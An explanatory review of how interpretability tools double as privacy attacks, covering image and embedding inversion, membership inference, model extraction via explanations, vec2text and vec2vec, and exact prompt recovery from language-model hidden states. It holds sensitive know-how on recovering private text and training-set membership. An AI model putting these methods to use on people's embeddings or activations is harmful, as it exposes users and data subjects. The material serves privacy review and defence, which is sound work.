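# Interpretability methods as tools for data recovery, membership inference and model copying

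## What interpretability tools read and what privacy attacks take

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Developers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but they do not write the rules the trained network follows, and they almost never know them. Interpretability researchers try to work out those rules, mostly from the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for dangerous behaviour and finer control of AI systems among the reasons for this research.

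A model computes those numbers from the text or image a user supplies, using parameters it learned from other people's records. A method that turns the numbers back into something readable can therefore expose the user, the people in the training data, or the company that owns the model. Security researchers study these exposures as inversion, membership inference and model extraction.

### One sentence inside a language model

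Suppose a user types "Maria Lopez has a biopsy on Tuesday." The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sentence might become nine tokens, with "biopsy" split in two and the full stop counted separately. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list and mixes in information from other tokens. An activation is any list of numbers that a model computes internally while processing an input. A hidden state is the activation that a language model holds for one token at one layer.

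A model with 40 layers computes 360 hidden states for a seven-word sentence that splits into nine tokens. If each hidden state has 5,000 entries, that makes 1.8 million numbers. In most chat models, a token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the full stop may carry traces of both the name and the biopsy mentioned earlier in the sentence.

After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into logits, a raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities, and the software uses them to pick the next token.

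If the sentence also goes into a searchable archive, a model (often a separate one) condenses it into an embedding, a single fixed-length vector that represents the whole text. A search for "upcoming medical appointments" then embeds the query and looks for stored vectors close to it. This only works if texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, so a useful embedding has to contain much of the text's meaning.

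### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property of a text from the model's activations. To build one for health topics, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, some about health and some not, saves the activations, and trains the classifier to separate the two groups. If it also works on new sentences, the activations carry that property in a form a simple program can pick out. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, which need not be the variables the model uses. This is a weakness for researchers trying to understand the model, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether a user's message was about her health.

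Feature-importance explanations score each part of an input by how much it mattered to a decision. For a refused loan, existing debts might get most of the weight and income a little. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple model to the original model's answers on inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP, also widely used, divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. For images, many methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output would change if a given pixel changed.

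A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with $4,000 more income. It helps the applicant see what to change, but it also reveals a point close to the boundary where the model's decision changes.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that exploit explanations. It defines an explanation as e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R), where f_D is a model trained on a dataset D, x is the input, and R is whatever else the explaining software needs. R can include a reference dataset or even training examples, so an explanation of one person's case may depend on other people's records.

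Sparse autoencoders are used because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then label each entry by the texts that activate it. For the example sentence, the active entries might be those for medical procedures, personal names and weekdays.

An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activations and describes their content in words, for example "a note about someone's medical appointment". Unlike a probe, it doesn't need someone to choose a property in advance, which makes it convenient for open-ended exploration but also harder to vet.

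### The attacks

Rigaki and Garcia (2020), in *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning*, distinguish the people whose data went into a model, the model's owner, its customers, and the adversary, who may also be a customer. Which of these parties an attack harms depends on the type of attack.

Inversion means recovering all or part of an input or record from a vector, an output or an explanation. An attacker who obtained the stored embedding of Maria's sentence and rebuilt the text from it would have inverted the embedding. The victim may be a person in the training data or, as here, a user whose input the model only processed. Attribute inference is a partial inversion that recovers one hidden trait, such as age or sex.

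Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from that dataset or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker has to say which it was. The records need to come from the same population because, if all the members were from 2023 and all the non-members from 2025, an attacker could win by reading dates, without using the model.

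The simplest membership inference attack measures a model's loss, its measure of error, on a record. Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so a record with unusually low loss is more likely to have been in the training set.

Membership inference tells an attacker only whether a person's record was in the training data, but that can be sensitive. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a certain disease, where knowing that someone's record was used reveals that they have the disease. People can also use the same test to check whether a company trained on their data without permission.

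Model extraction is an attack on the model's owner in which the attacker uses the model's responses to build a copy of it or recover some of its parameters. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that, for many kinds of network, responses alone can't identify the exact original. For instance, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving those coming out leaves the network's answers unchanged. The most an attacker can get from responses is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same answer as the original on every possible input. Some attackers want a free substitute for an expensive model, while others want a copy whose weights and activations they can use to plan further attacks on the original, including membership inference.

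### Reconstructing images in the mid-2010s

Researchers in both interpretability and privacy learn maps from a representation back to content. The two fields were doing this at about the same time, with closely related methods, well before today's language models.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how much of a picture survives inside an image-recognition network. They took the activation that the network computed for a photograph at some layer, started from random noise, and adjusted the noise step by step until its activation matched. Formally, they looked for the image x that minimises

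‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where Φ₀ is the activation of the original photograph, Φ(x) is the activation of the candidate, and R(x) is a penalty on images that don't look natural (R has nothing to do with the R in the formula for explanations). The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. They ran this on 100 photographs that the network had not trained on, layer by layer.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the early layers were almost fully invertible. They recovered photographically faithful images from all the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, though the images grew fuzzier with depth. The final layer holds only 1,000 scores, one per category, which are the image classifier's counterpart of logits. They still recovered recognisable parts of the original object from these scores, though sometimes in several copies and in the wrong places.

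They also reported an average error of 8.5% for that final layer, the lowest of any layer at their chosen settings. This error measures the distance between two activations, not between two pictures. Very different images can produce nearly the same 1,000 scores, so an attacker could match the scores almost perfectly and still have the wrong picture.

A year later Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network on pairs of images and activations to reconstruct each image directly from its activation. Because they trained it to minimise average pixel error, it returns roughly the average of all the natural images that could have produced a given activation, and the blur shows how much of the image the activation leaves undetermined. Training was slow, but each reconstruction then took about 5 milliseconds, compared with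 about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. The method recovered an image's colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted older, hand-designed image features computed from greyscale versions of the photographs. The features held no colour information, but the reconstructions often had the right colours, especially for grass, sky and sea, because the decoder had learned from its training photographs what colours these usually are. A reconstruction always combines information from the feature vector with what the decoder learned in training, and only the information from the vector counts as a leak.

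Meanwhile, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues approached the problem through privacy research. They first attacked a medical model that helps tailor treatment to a patient's genes. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports their finding that an attacker with access to the model and some demographic facts about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart then attacked face recognition. *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning through Data Obfuscation* (2018) describes how the attacker starts with a person's name and searches for the image that the model matches to that name with the highest confidence. The search produced a recognisable face.

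Much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, Fredrikson's adjusts an image until the network's response matches a target. Mahendran and Vedaldi's target was the activation of one particular photograph, while Fredrikson's was a label, so his search produces something typical of the whole class. Melis and colleagues argue that the faces resembled training photographs only because every photograph in a class showed the same person. When they used a related technique on a gender classifier, it produced a generic female face, with no way to tell whether any specific woman's photograph was in the training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also describes Fredrikson's attack as reconstructing class representatives, and says it cannot directly reconstruct training data.

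*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) distinguishes data reconstruction, which rebuilds one input from the model's output on it, from training class inference, which finds a typical member of a class. Researchers who wanted to understand networks had got further on data reconstruction than those who set out to show a privacy risk, but they already had the activation of the picture they wanted to recover. Fredrikson's attacker needed only a name and the model, and recovering a recognisable face still harms the person it shows. *The Secret Revealer* later improved on this attack, reporting identification accuracy about 75% better than earlier methods.

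The overlap is even closer for single traits. *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, by Shmatikov and Song, plots the activations of a gender classifier layer by layer, a routine step in interpretability work. The top layer grouped faces by gender, but lower layers also separated them by race, which was not part of the task. A probe for race on those layers and an attribute-inference attack on them would be the same classifier, trained in the same way. The two uses differ in whose activations the classifier is run on and whether that person agreed.

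The parallel is looser for the other two attacks. Membership inference decodes one fact about the training set, and model extraction recovers the model's behaviour. Interpretability tools therefore help with both mainly by supplying extra signals, such as gradients or points near a decision boundary.

### The measures

Exact-match rate is the share of texts that an attacker recovers word for word. If an attacker recovers "Maria Lopez has a biopsy on Thursday" and one word differs from the original, the attempt counts as a failure, even though it reveals nearly everything. A low exact-match rate is therefore weak evidence of safety.

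In membership inference, the attacker usually scores each record and calls it a member if the score passes some threshold. AUC, the area under the curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC also suits other yes-or-no attacks. Melis and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.9 when inferring whether a certain person appeared in a batch of training photographs, so a batch with that person scored higher than one without about nine times in ten.

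Carlini and colleagues object that averages of this kind hide what matters for privacy. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, even though the first does serious harm to the people it identifies and the second is useless.

Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for example, an attacker wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 non-members. If the attacker also catches 500 of 10,000 members, the true-positive rate is 5%. The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on whether an attack works. When Carlini and colleagues tried the simple low-loss attack on an ordinary image classifier, it was 60% accurate on an even mix of members and non-members,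 but it caught no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its advantage over guessing came almost entirely from recognising non-members.

Even this measure does not show how often an attacker's accusations are correct, because that also depends on how rare members are. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, an attacker with a 5% true-positive rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate makes about 20 false accusations for every correct one.

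Fidelity is the share of inputs on which a copied model gives the same answer as the original, while accuracy is the share on which the copy is right. If the original gets 10 inputs in 100 wrong, a copy that repeats all 10 mistakes has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, and a copy that gets everything right has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester picks, since two models can agree on ordinary loan applications and disagree on unusual ones. It can't be compared with the other measures either. Oksuz and colleagues warn that 93% fidelity in a copy and an AUC of 0.93 in membership inference describe different security properties.

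## Setting out what is exposed, to whom, and what the tool adds

A reviewer can learn little from an attack's success rate without knowing what the attacker wanted and already had. A review therefore starts by identifying the asset at risk, the person whose data it is, the person asking for the explanation, and the attacker. Oksuz and colleagues call these people the data subject, the caller and the adversary, and want researchers to specify each one because it is easy to assume that two of them are the same person.

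Suppose a clinic pastes "Maria Lopez has a biopsy on Tuesday" into a language model that another company hosts, and gets back a list of active features. The asset is the information that Maria has a biopsy, Maria is the data subject, and the clinic is the caller. If the clinic is also the attacker, it learns nothing new about Maria from the list, since it typed the sentence. But the same list could reveal the biopsy to an attacker who didn't see the sentence, such as a contractor who can open the clinic's usage dashboard but not its messages.

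One tool can also put several assets at risk. Here the hosting company might worry about Maria, its model and the people in its training data, and each needs its own answers.

### Why "black-box" and "white-box" are too coarse

Security papers usually describe an attacker's access as black-box, meaning the attacker sees only outputs, or white-box, meaning the attacker sees weights, activations or gradients. But a service can keep its weights secret and still return a gradient with every answer as an explanation. For a linear model, that gradient is the list of weights, and for larger networks it can make copying much easier. Calling this access "black-box" leaves out the gradient, while calling it "white-box" wrongly implies that the customer can inspect the model directly.

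Adding a middle category doesn't help much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to internals, covering input embeddings, hidden activations and log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens). This category may be good enough for arranging safety tests, but it is too broad for a privacy review, because a few log-probabilities describe the next token, while hidden activations may carry traces of everything the user wrote.

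Services called black-box differ in what they expose. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They could include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite because those services return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which return none.

Oksuz and colleagues therefore record what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the service returns. Their full description of an attack has six parts: the goal and asset, the attacker's knowledge of the model, the form of the prediction (a bare label or a set of scores, for example), how the attacker gets the explanation, any other data they hold, and the number of queries.

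### Five routes to an explanation

Earlier work mostly left out how the attacker gets the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues find five ways across their 25 studies.

Most often the service releases the explanation. A customer submits a record and receives a decision along with, for example, a counterfactual. The attacker is usually the person submitting the record, but the exposed data can belong to someone else. NICE, one method for generating counterfactuals, finds the nearest record that gets the opposite decision from the model and copies its values into the customer's record until the decision changes. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods of this kind use real training records to make their answers more realistic. A refused loan applicant could therefore receive values from another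 applicant's file.

Switching explanations off does not always prevent attacks that use them, because an attacker can sometimes derive them. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a stand-in for an image classifier that gave no explanations. They used the stand-in's explanations to learn to predict the missing ones, and these predictions helped them reconstruct the original images.

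Anyone who can see a language model's log-probabilities can compute a simple explanation directly. Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from a prompt and recorded how much the model's preference between two answers changed. They also checked whether an open model's scores could stand in for a closed model's. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, an open model's predictions typically accounted for about 67% of the variation in a closed model's predictions, but its sentence scores accounted for only about 40%. The gap suggests that explanations from a stand-in language model may be a poor guide to the real one, though they weren't testing a privacy attack.

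An attacker can also obtain a report that the service made for somebody else. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, describe a loan applicant who receives a report of Shapley values, the game-theory scores that SHAP approximates. The report leaves out the applicant's details, so the bank may pass it to an outside firm for analysis, or the applicant may post it online. An attacker who has studied how the same service scores other inputs can infer those details from the report. In tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM platforms, an attacker with 100 queries and some similar data recovered the private features with an average error of 10%. An attacker without such data recovered at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. The attack works even if the applicant's record was not in the training data.

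Babaei and colleagues studied an attacker who collects counterfactuals that a service has given to many different users, and found that membership inference could succeed. Because the attacker never queries the model, a cap on queries per customer offers no protection.

Engineers, auditors and anyone else who can run debugging tools on the model have privileged access to it. Cohen and Giryes (*Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, 2022) inferred whether a record was in the training data from its self-influence, an estimate of how much training on the record changed the model's error on that same record. Self-influence was an excellent indicator of membership on three image datasets. An ordinary customer couldn't calculate it, because it requires access to the model's internals.

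Finally, a company may publish a permanent artifact such as a global surrogate, a simple model (a decision tree, for example) that imitates a complicated model on all inputs. Oksuz and colleagues cite work by Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, who found that such a surrogate can leak more about membership than the model it imitates. Once people have downloaded the surrogate, the company can't count their queries or take the surrogate back.

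### What the explanation adds

An attack that uses an explanation might have worked nearly as well without it. Marginal leakage is the difference the explanation makes. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

Δ_XAI = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

where XAI is short for explainable AI, A is the attack and M is a measure of its success. The attacker sees the prediction o, has other data and knowledge K, and can make Q queries. The explanation e appears only in the first term. If M measures error, so that lower is better for the attacker, the sign flips.

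Oksuz and colleagues report one comparison from Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations Leak*, who took a dataset of 14,980 brainwave (EEG) readings and trained a network on part of it to tell whether a person's eyes were open or closed. They then attacked it with shadow models, which are imitations that the attacker trains on data of known membership to learn how members and non-members differ. Without counterfactuals, the attack's accuracy at inferring membership was 58%. With them it was 77%, so

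Δ_XAI = 77% − 58% = 19 percentage points.

That difference measures the explanation's effect only if everything else stays the same: the target model and its training data, the form of the prediction, the attacker's other data, the query budget, the attack method, the test records and the measure of success. Many studies change several of these at once. Oksuz and colleagues point to a membership attack by Liu and colleagues that combined explanations with a new way of querying the model. A version without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so the explanations can't account for the whole gain.

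Query budgets need care because one request for a LIME explanation can make the service run its model many times. A query with an explanation may therefore give the attacker far more information than a query without one.

Ezzeddine and colleagues compared the two settings more carefully than most. They used the same data split and general method in both, changing whether the attacker's shadow data and final classifier included counterfactuals, and they averaged the results over five runs. But the 19-point difference they report is hard to interpret.

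Precision, the share of records flagged as members that really are members, rose only from 70% to 71%. Recall, the share of members that the attack catches, rose from 58% to 77%, as did accuracy. Recall and accuracy always match when software averages recall over members and non-members in proportion to their numbers, so the recall figure here probably gives no information beyond accuracy.

Ezzeddine and colleagues also don't report what share of the records in the attack's test were members. They used 45% of the data to train the target model, 45% for the shadow models and 10% for validation. If they tested the attack on the target's training records and the validation records, about 82% of the test records were members. Calling every record a member would then be about 82% accurate, which is higher than the attack's accuracy with counterfactuals.

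On that mix, an attacker who guessed blindly and called 63% of records members would score about 58%. Calling 93% of them members would raise the score to about 77%. Precision, if averaged over both groups like recall, would be about 70% in either case. The whole improvement could therefore occur because the attacker called more records members, even if it was no better at distinguishing them from non-members.

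This is a guess about the test set, but another result in the paper supports it. When Ezzeddine and colleagues trained the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model, the attack without counterfactuals scored as low as 26%. Random guessing on an evenly mixed test set would score about 50%, so a score that low suggests the mix was uneven.

The EEG result is therefore weak evidence of how much counterfactuals add, but this does not show that they are safe. Comparing the true-positive rates with and without counterfactuals, at a fixed, low false-positive rate, would be much more informative.

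### One company, three possible releases

A company that hosts a closed language model, which customers can use but whose weights they cannot download, might weigh three options: (a) showing customers which features their text activates, (b) releasing an activation verbaliser for somebody else's open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and (c) publishing only a paper about its method.

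| Release | Main asset | Attacker | Route | Compare with an attacker who has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Feature activations for customers | The closed model, its training data, and any text the viewer did not write | A customer, or someone who sees a customer's results | Released by the service; leaked report | The model's ordinary answers only |
| (b) Verbaliser for an open-weight model | Private text that other people process with the open model | Anyone who obtains activations from that text | Permanent artifact | The same activations and existing decoding tools |
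| (c) Paper only | Private text in any system where the method works | Anyone able to rebuild the tool and obtain activations | Derived by the attacker | The same access and earlier publications |

Option (a) has precedents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* describes a test in which Anthropic gave developers access to some of Claude's internal features. In December 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, a service that let customers build classifiers from feature activations in open-weight Llama models. With a closed model, a customer learns little from features that describe her own message. The risk is greater if the model has also read something she can't see, such as confidential instructions from the business whose app she is using, because the hidden states at her words can contain information from earlier text.

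Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is close to option (b). Anthropic used verbalisers internally on its closed Claude models, but released trained ones only for open models. A release like this doesn't give outsiders any activations from the closed model. The people exposed are users of the open model, and only if an attacker obtains their activations some other way, such as from a leaked log. The company may have no relationship with these users.

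The number of people exposed can also grow after release. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence that verbalisers also work on fine-tuned (further trained) versions of the model they were built for. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) applied one of these released verbalisers, unchanged, to activations translated from other models. A classifier given the verbaliser's descriptions was 85% to 94% accurate for those models, compared with 95% for the model the verbaliser was built for. A review of option (b) that covers only the named model would miss users of the fine-tuned versions and other models.

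With option (c), readers get a method but no working tool and no activations. They would have to train the verbaliser themselves, which Anthropic describes as expensive, and they still couldn't get hidden states out of the company's closed model. But the paper could leak data directly if its examples included real users' text.

The 25 studies offer little direct help with any of these options. Thirteen cover model extraction, nine membership inference and four inversion, with one study counted twice. Nearly all of them test attacks on models that work on tables or images, and none tests an attack on a language model. The selection is deliberately narrower than that of *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), which reviewed 57 articles and included defences and accidental disclosures. Newer work has also kept to tables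 and images. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) reported membership inference with success rates of up to 0.95 from a single explanation per record, tested on four tabular and two image datasets.

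## Checking whether text can be recovered from embeddings and hidden states

Suppose Maria's clinic deletes her sentence but keeps its embedding so that staff can still search the archive. Whether the clinic still has a record of her biopsy depends on how much of the sentence someone could rebuild from the embedding. Many companies assume that almost no text can be recovered from a list of numbers, so they keep the text to themselves but send the embeddings to an outside database service.

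### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Early attacks on text embeddings recovered little more than an unordered set of likely words. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages with a method they named vec2text. They treated the problem as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest to the stolen one:

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e)

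Here e is the stolen embedding, φ(x) is the embedding of a candidate text x, and cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This resembles Mahendran and Vedaldi's search for an image, except that a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, and there are far too many texts to try them all.

Morris and colleagues trained one model to turn an embedding into a rough first guess at the text and a second model to improve guesses. The attack embeds the guess, then gives the second model the guessed text, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model writes a corrected guess, and the correction step repeats. In one example, a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, the first guess had the wrong birth date and the wrong town, and its embedding had a similarity of 0.85 to the stolen one. The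 third guess lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original text exactly.

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from comparing the embedding of each guess with the target embedding. When Morris and colleagues trained a version that corrected its guesses without embedding them, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the version with this feedback. So the attacker needs to be able to run the same embedding model, which any paying customer can do if the model is commercial.

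The attack's first guess never exactly matched the original text on 32-token Wikipedia passages. After 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidates at each round, it recovered 92% of the passages exactly. Longer texts were much harder to recover. At about 81 tokens, using embeddings from an OpenAI model of the time, the rate fell to 8%, although most of the individual words were still correct. Morris and colleagues also tested the attack on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names replacing the patients' real ones. It recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

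In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the released models and got 94% on the 32-token passages. They found that each model worked best on texts of the length it was trained on. One trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly. Morris and colleagues had reported 61% for this test, using a separate model that they never released.

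Seputis and colleagues then tested two attack models on passwords from a real leak. One recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, even though a password has little meaning for an embedding to capture. The other, which attacked a different embedder, recovered none. A reviewer may therefore learn more from a failed attack about how the attacker's model was built than about the embedding.

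### The 2026 retest on commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted vec2text to two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They also retested GTR-base, the older open model behind the 92% figure. They used 800 English texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the share of texts they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

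| Texts | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

People are most likely to quote the 47.4% figure, but Elaasar and Lopes qualify it in several ways. The health texts are prompts that people might type to a chatbot, not clinical notes. They were selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital", and many may follow the same template ("What are the symptoms of..."), which would make them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. They also trained each attack model only once and give no confidence intervals.

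With 800 texts, the 47.4% has a margin of sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between health and general instructions. The results could also change with a second training run, but by how much is unknown.

Elaasar and Lopes also didn't run the attack with no embedding, or with the wrong one, for comparison, so they can't separate what came from the vector from what the attack model had already learned about English. This probably matters little for exact matches, because an attacker without the vectors couldn't tell the 800 prompts apart and would match only a few by luck. It matters more for their looser measure, a similarity score that was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose. Two questions built on the same template might score well even if they were about different diseases.

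None of these figures is an upper limit on what can be recovered. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, while Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9% of a different set of passages from the same embedder. Elaasar and Lopes also allowed only five corrections, compared with 50 in the earlier test, and followed one candidate at a time. They trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, which would have hurt the attack on texts this short if the finding about length by Seputis and colleagues carries over. An attacker who allowed more corrections and followed more candidates could well recover more.

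Training took about 61 hours on five GPUs for each commercial model, which is a modest amount of compute for a company but a noticeable amount for an individual. The attacker trains once per embedding model and can then try to recover text from any vector that model produced.

### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Outsiders can sometimes identify an embedding model even when a company keeps its name secret to protect its vectors. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified a search system's model from a list of candidates using only which documents the system returned, without rankings or scores. This works when the documents are public, because the attacker can then run each candidate model on the same collection and compare the results.

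*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with a harder case. The attacker has only a stolen database of vectors, without the original texts, and doesn't know which model produced the vectors and can't query it. The attacker does have a different embedding model and knows something general about the hidden documents, such as that they are in English. The paper's method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the embedding space of the attacker's model.

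This is possible without a single example of the same text in both spaces because two good embedding models should place roughly the same texts near each other, even though the numbers they assign look unrelated. Similarly, someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same country, one of them rotated, by comparing the distances between cities.

Jha and colleagues trained a network to align the two models' vectors by mapping them into a shared space and back out again. They trained a second network to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and trained the translator to make them hard to distinguish. They also trained the translator so that a vector sent to the other model's space and back would return to where it started, and vectors that were close before translation would stay close afterwards. When they removed any of the parts they tested, the translation failed.

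The full method could often match a translated vector to its correct counterpart among 8,192 candidates. For most pairs of text embedding models, its accuracy was above 90%.

The information this exposes depends on the documents. For tweets, Jha and colleagues checked whether the closest of 19 topic labels was correct. The label was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, about as good as using the right embedding model, so translation lost very little.

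For patient records, the test counted a success if at least one of the ten closest disease descriptions, out of 2,673, was correct. Vectors translated between models from different architecture families succeeded 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% for vectors from the right model. Translation therefore preserved some medical information but lost most of what the embeddings contained.

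Jha and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the text of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some information about the content of 80% of the emails. This is a much lower bar than an exact match. For example, an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a garbled line about an "upcoming expense statement". Other reconstructions revealed names of people and companies, dates and lunch orders.

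The method worked nearly as well with 50,000 vectors from the unknown model as with a million, but with 10,000 it found the right counterpart only 1% of the time. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. In their main experiments, the two models' training vectors came from different texts in the same Wikipedia-based collection. An attacker who has only a hospital's vectors might not have texts from a matching collection, which could make the translation worse.

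Five months later, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the adversarial training with a linear map that is close to a simple rotation. It aligned embeddings as well as the original method or better, using 60,000 vectors and an ordinary processor. A small database may still be hard to translate, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that an attacker lacks the computing power.

### Why different prompts give different hidden states

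Several operations inside a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, give the same output for different inputs when taken on their own. Until recently, many researchers assumed that the model's hidden states also lose some of the information in the prompt.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the model as a whole almost surely doesn't. A map is injective if no two inputs share an output. Write r(s; θ) for the hidden state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. If the parameters start from ordinary random values and go through any finite number T of training steps, then with probability 1

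s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length.

The proof considers two different prompts and the squared distance h(θ) between their last hidden states, where θ is the model's parameters. The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. Nikolaou and colleagues show that h is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that the usual building blocks of a transformer share. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first possibility by constructing, for any pair of prompts, parameters that separate the two. Random starting parameters therefore have probability zero of making the prompts collide.

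Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, keeps the probability of a collision at zero, because a step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but can't flatten it onto that line, apart from exceptions that again have no volume. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability that any two of them collide is also zero.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers and smooth training steps. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) proves a similar result for every layer and points out that the guarantee doesn't cover clipping large gradients or training at low precision. Developers of large models routinely do both, so for those models the evidence is experimental. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. In the final layer of Llama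 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above the 0.000001 threshold below which they would have counted a collision.

### Recovering the exact prompt

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits a given last hidden state, but it gives no practical way to find that prompt. SIPIT, a method from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers the prompt exactly, but the attacker must be able to run the model and have the hidden states at every position of one layer, not just the last.

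Having the hidden state at every position makes the problem far easier, because each hidden state depends only on the token at that position and the ones before it. The attacker can identify the first token from the first hidden state, then use that token and the second hidden state to identify the second, and so on. For a nine-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes at most 9 × 50,000 = 450,000 checks, compared with about 2 × 10⁴² for trying every possible nine-token sentence. SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, so it usually needs only a small fraction of the 450,000.

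Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens. SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower, related attack, also on GPT-2 small, to find out where it fails. The method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's hidden state matches the leaked one. It then looks for a real token near that vector. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly in the standard setting and 97.5% in the most thorough one.

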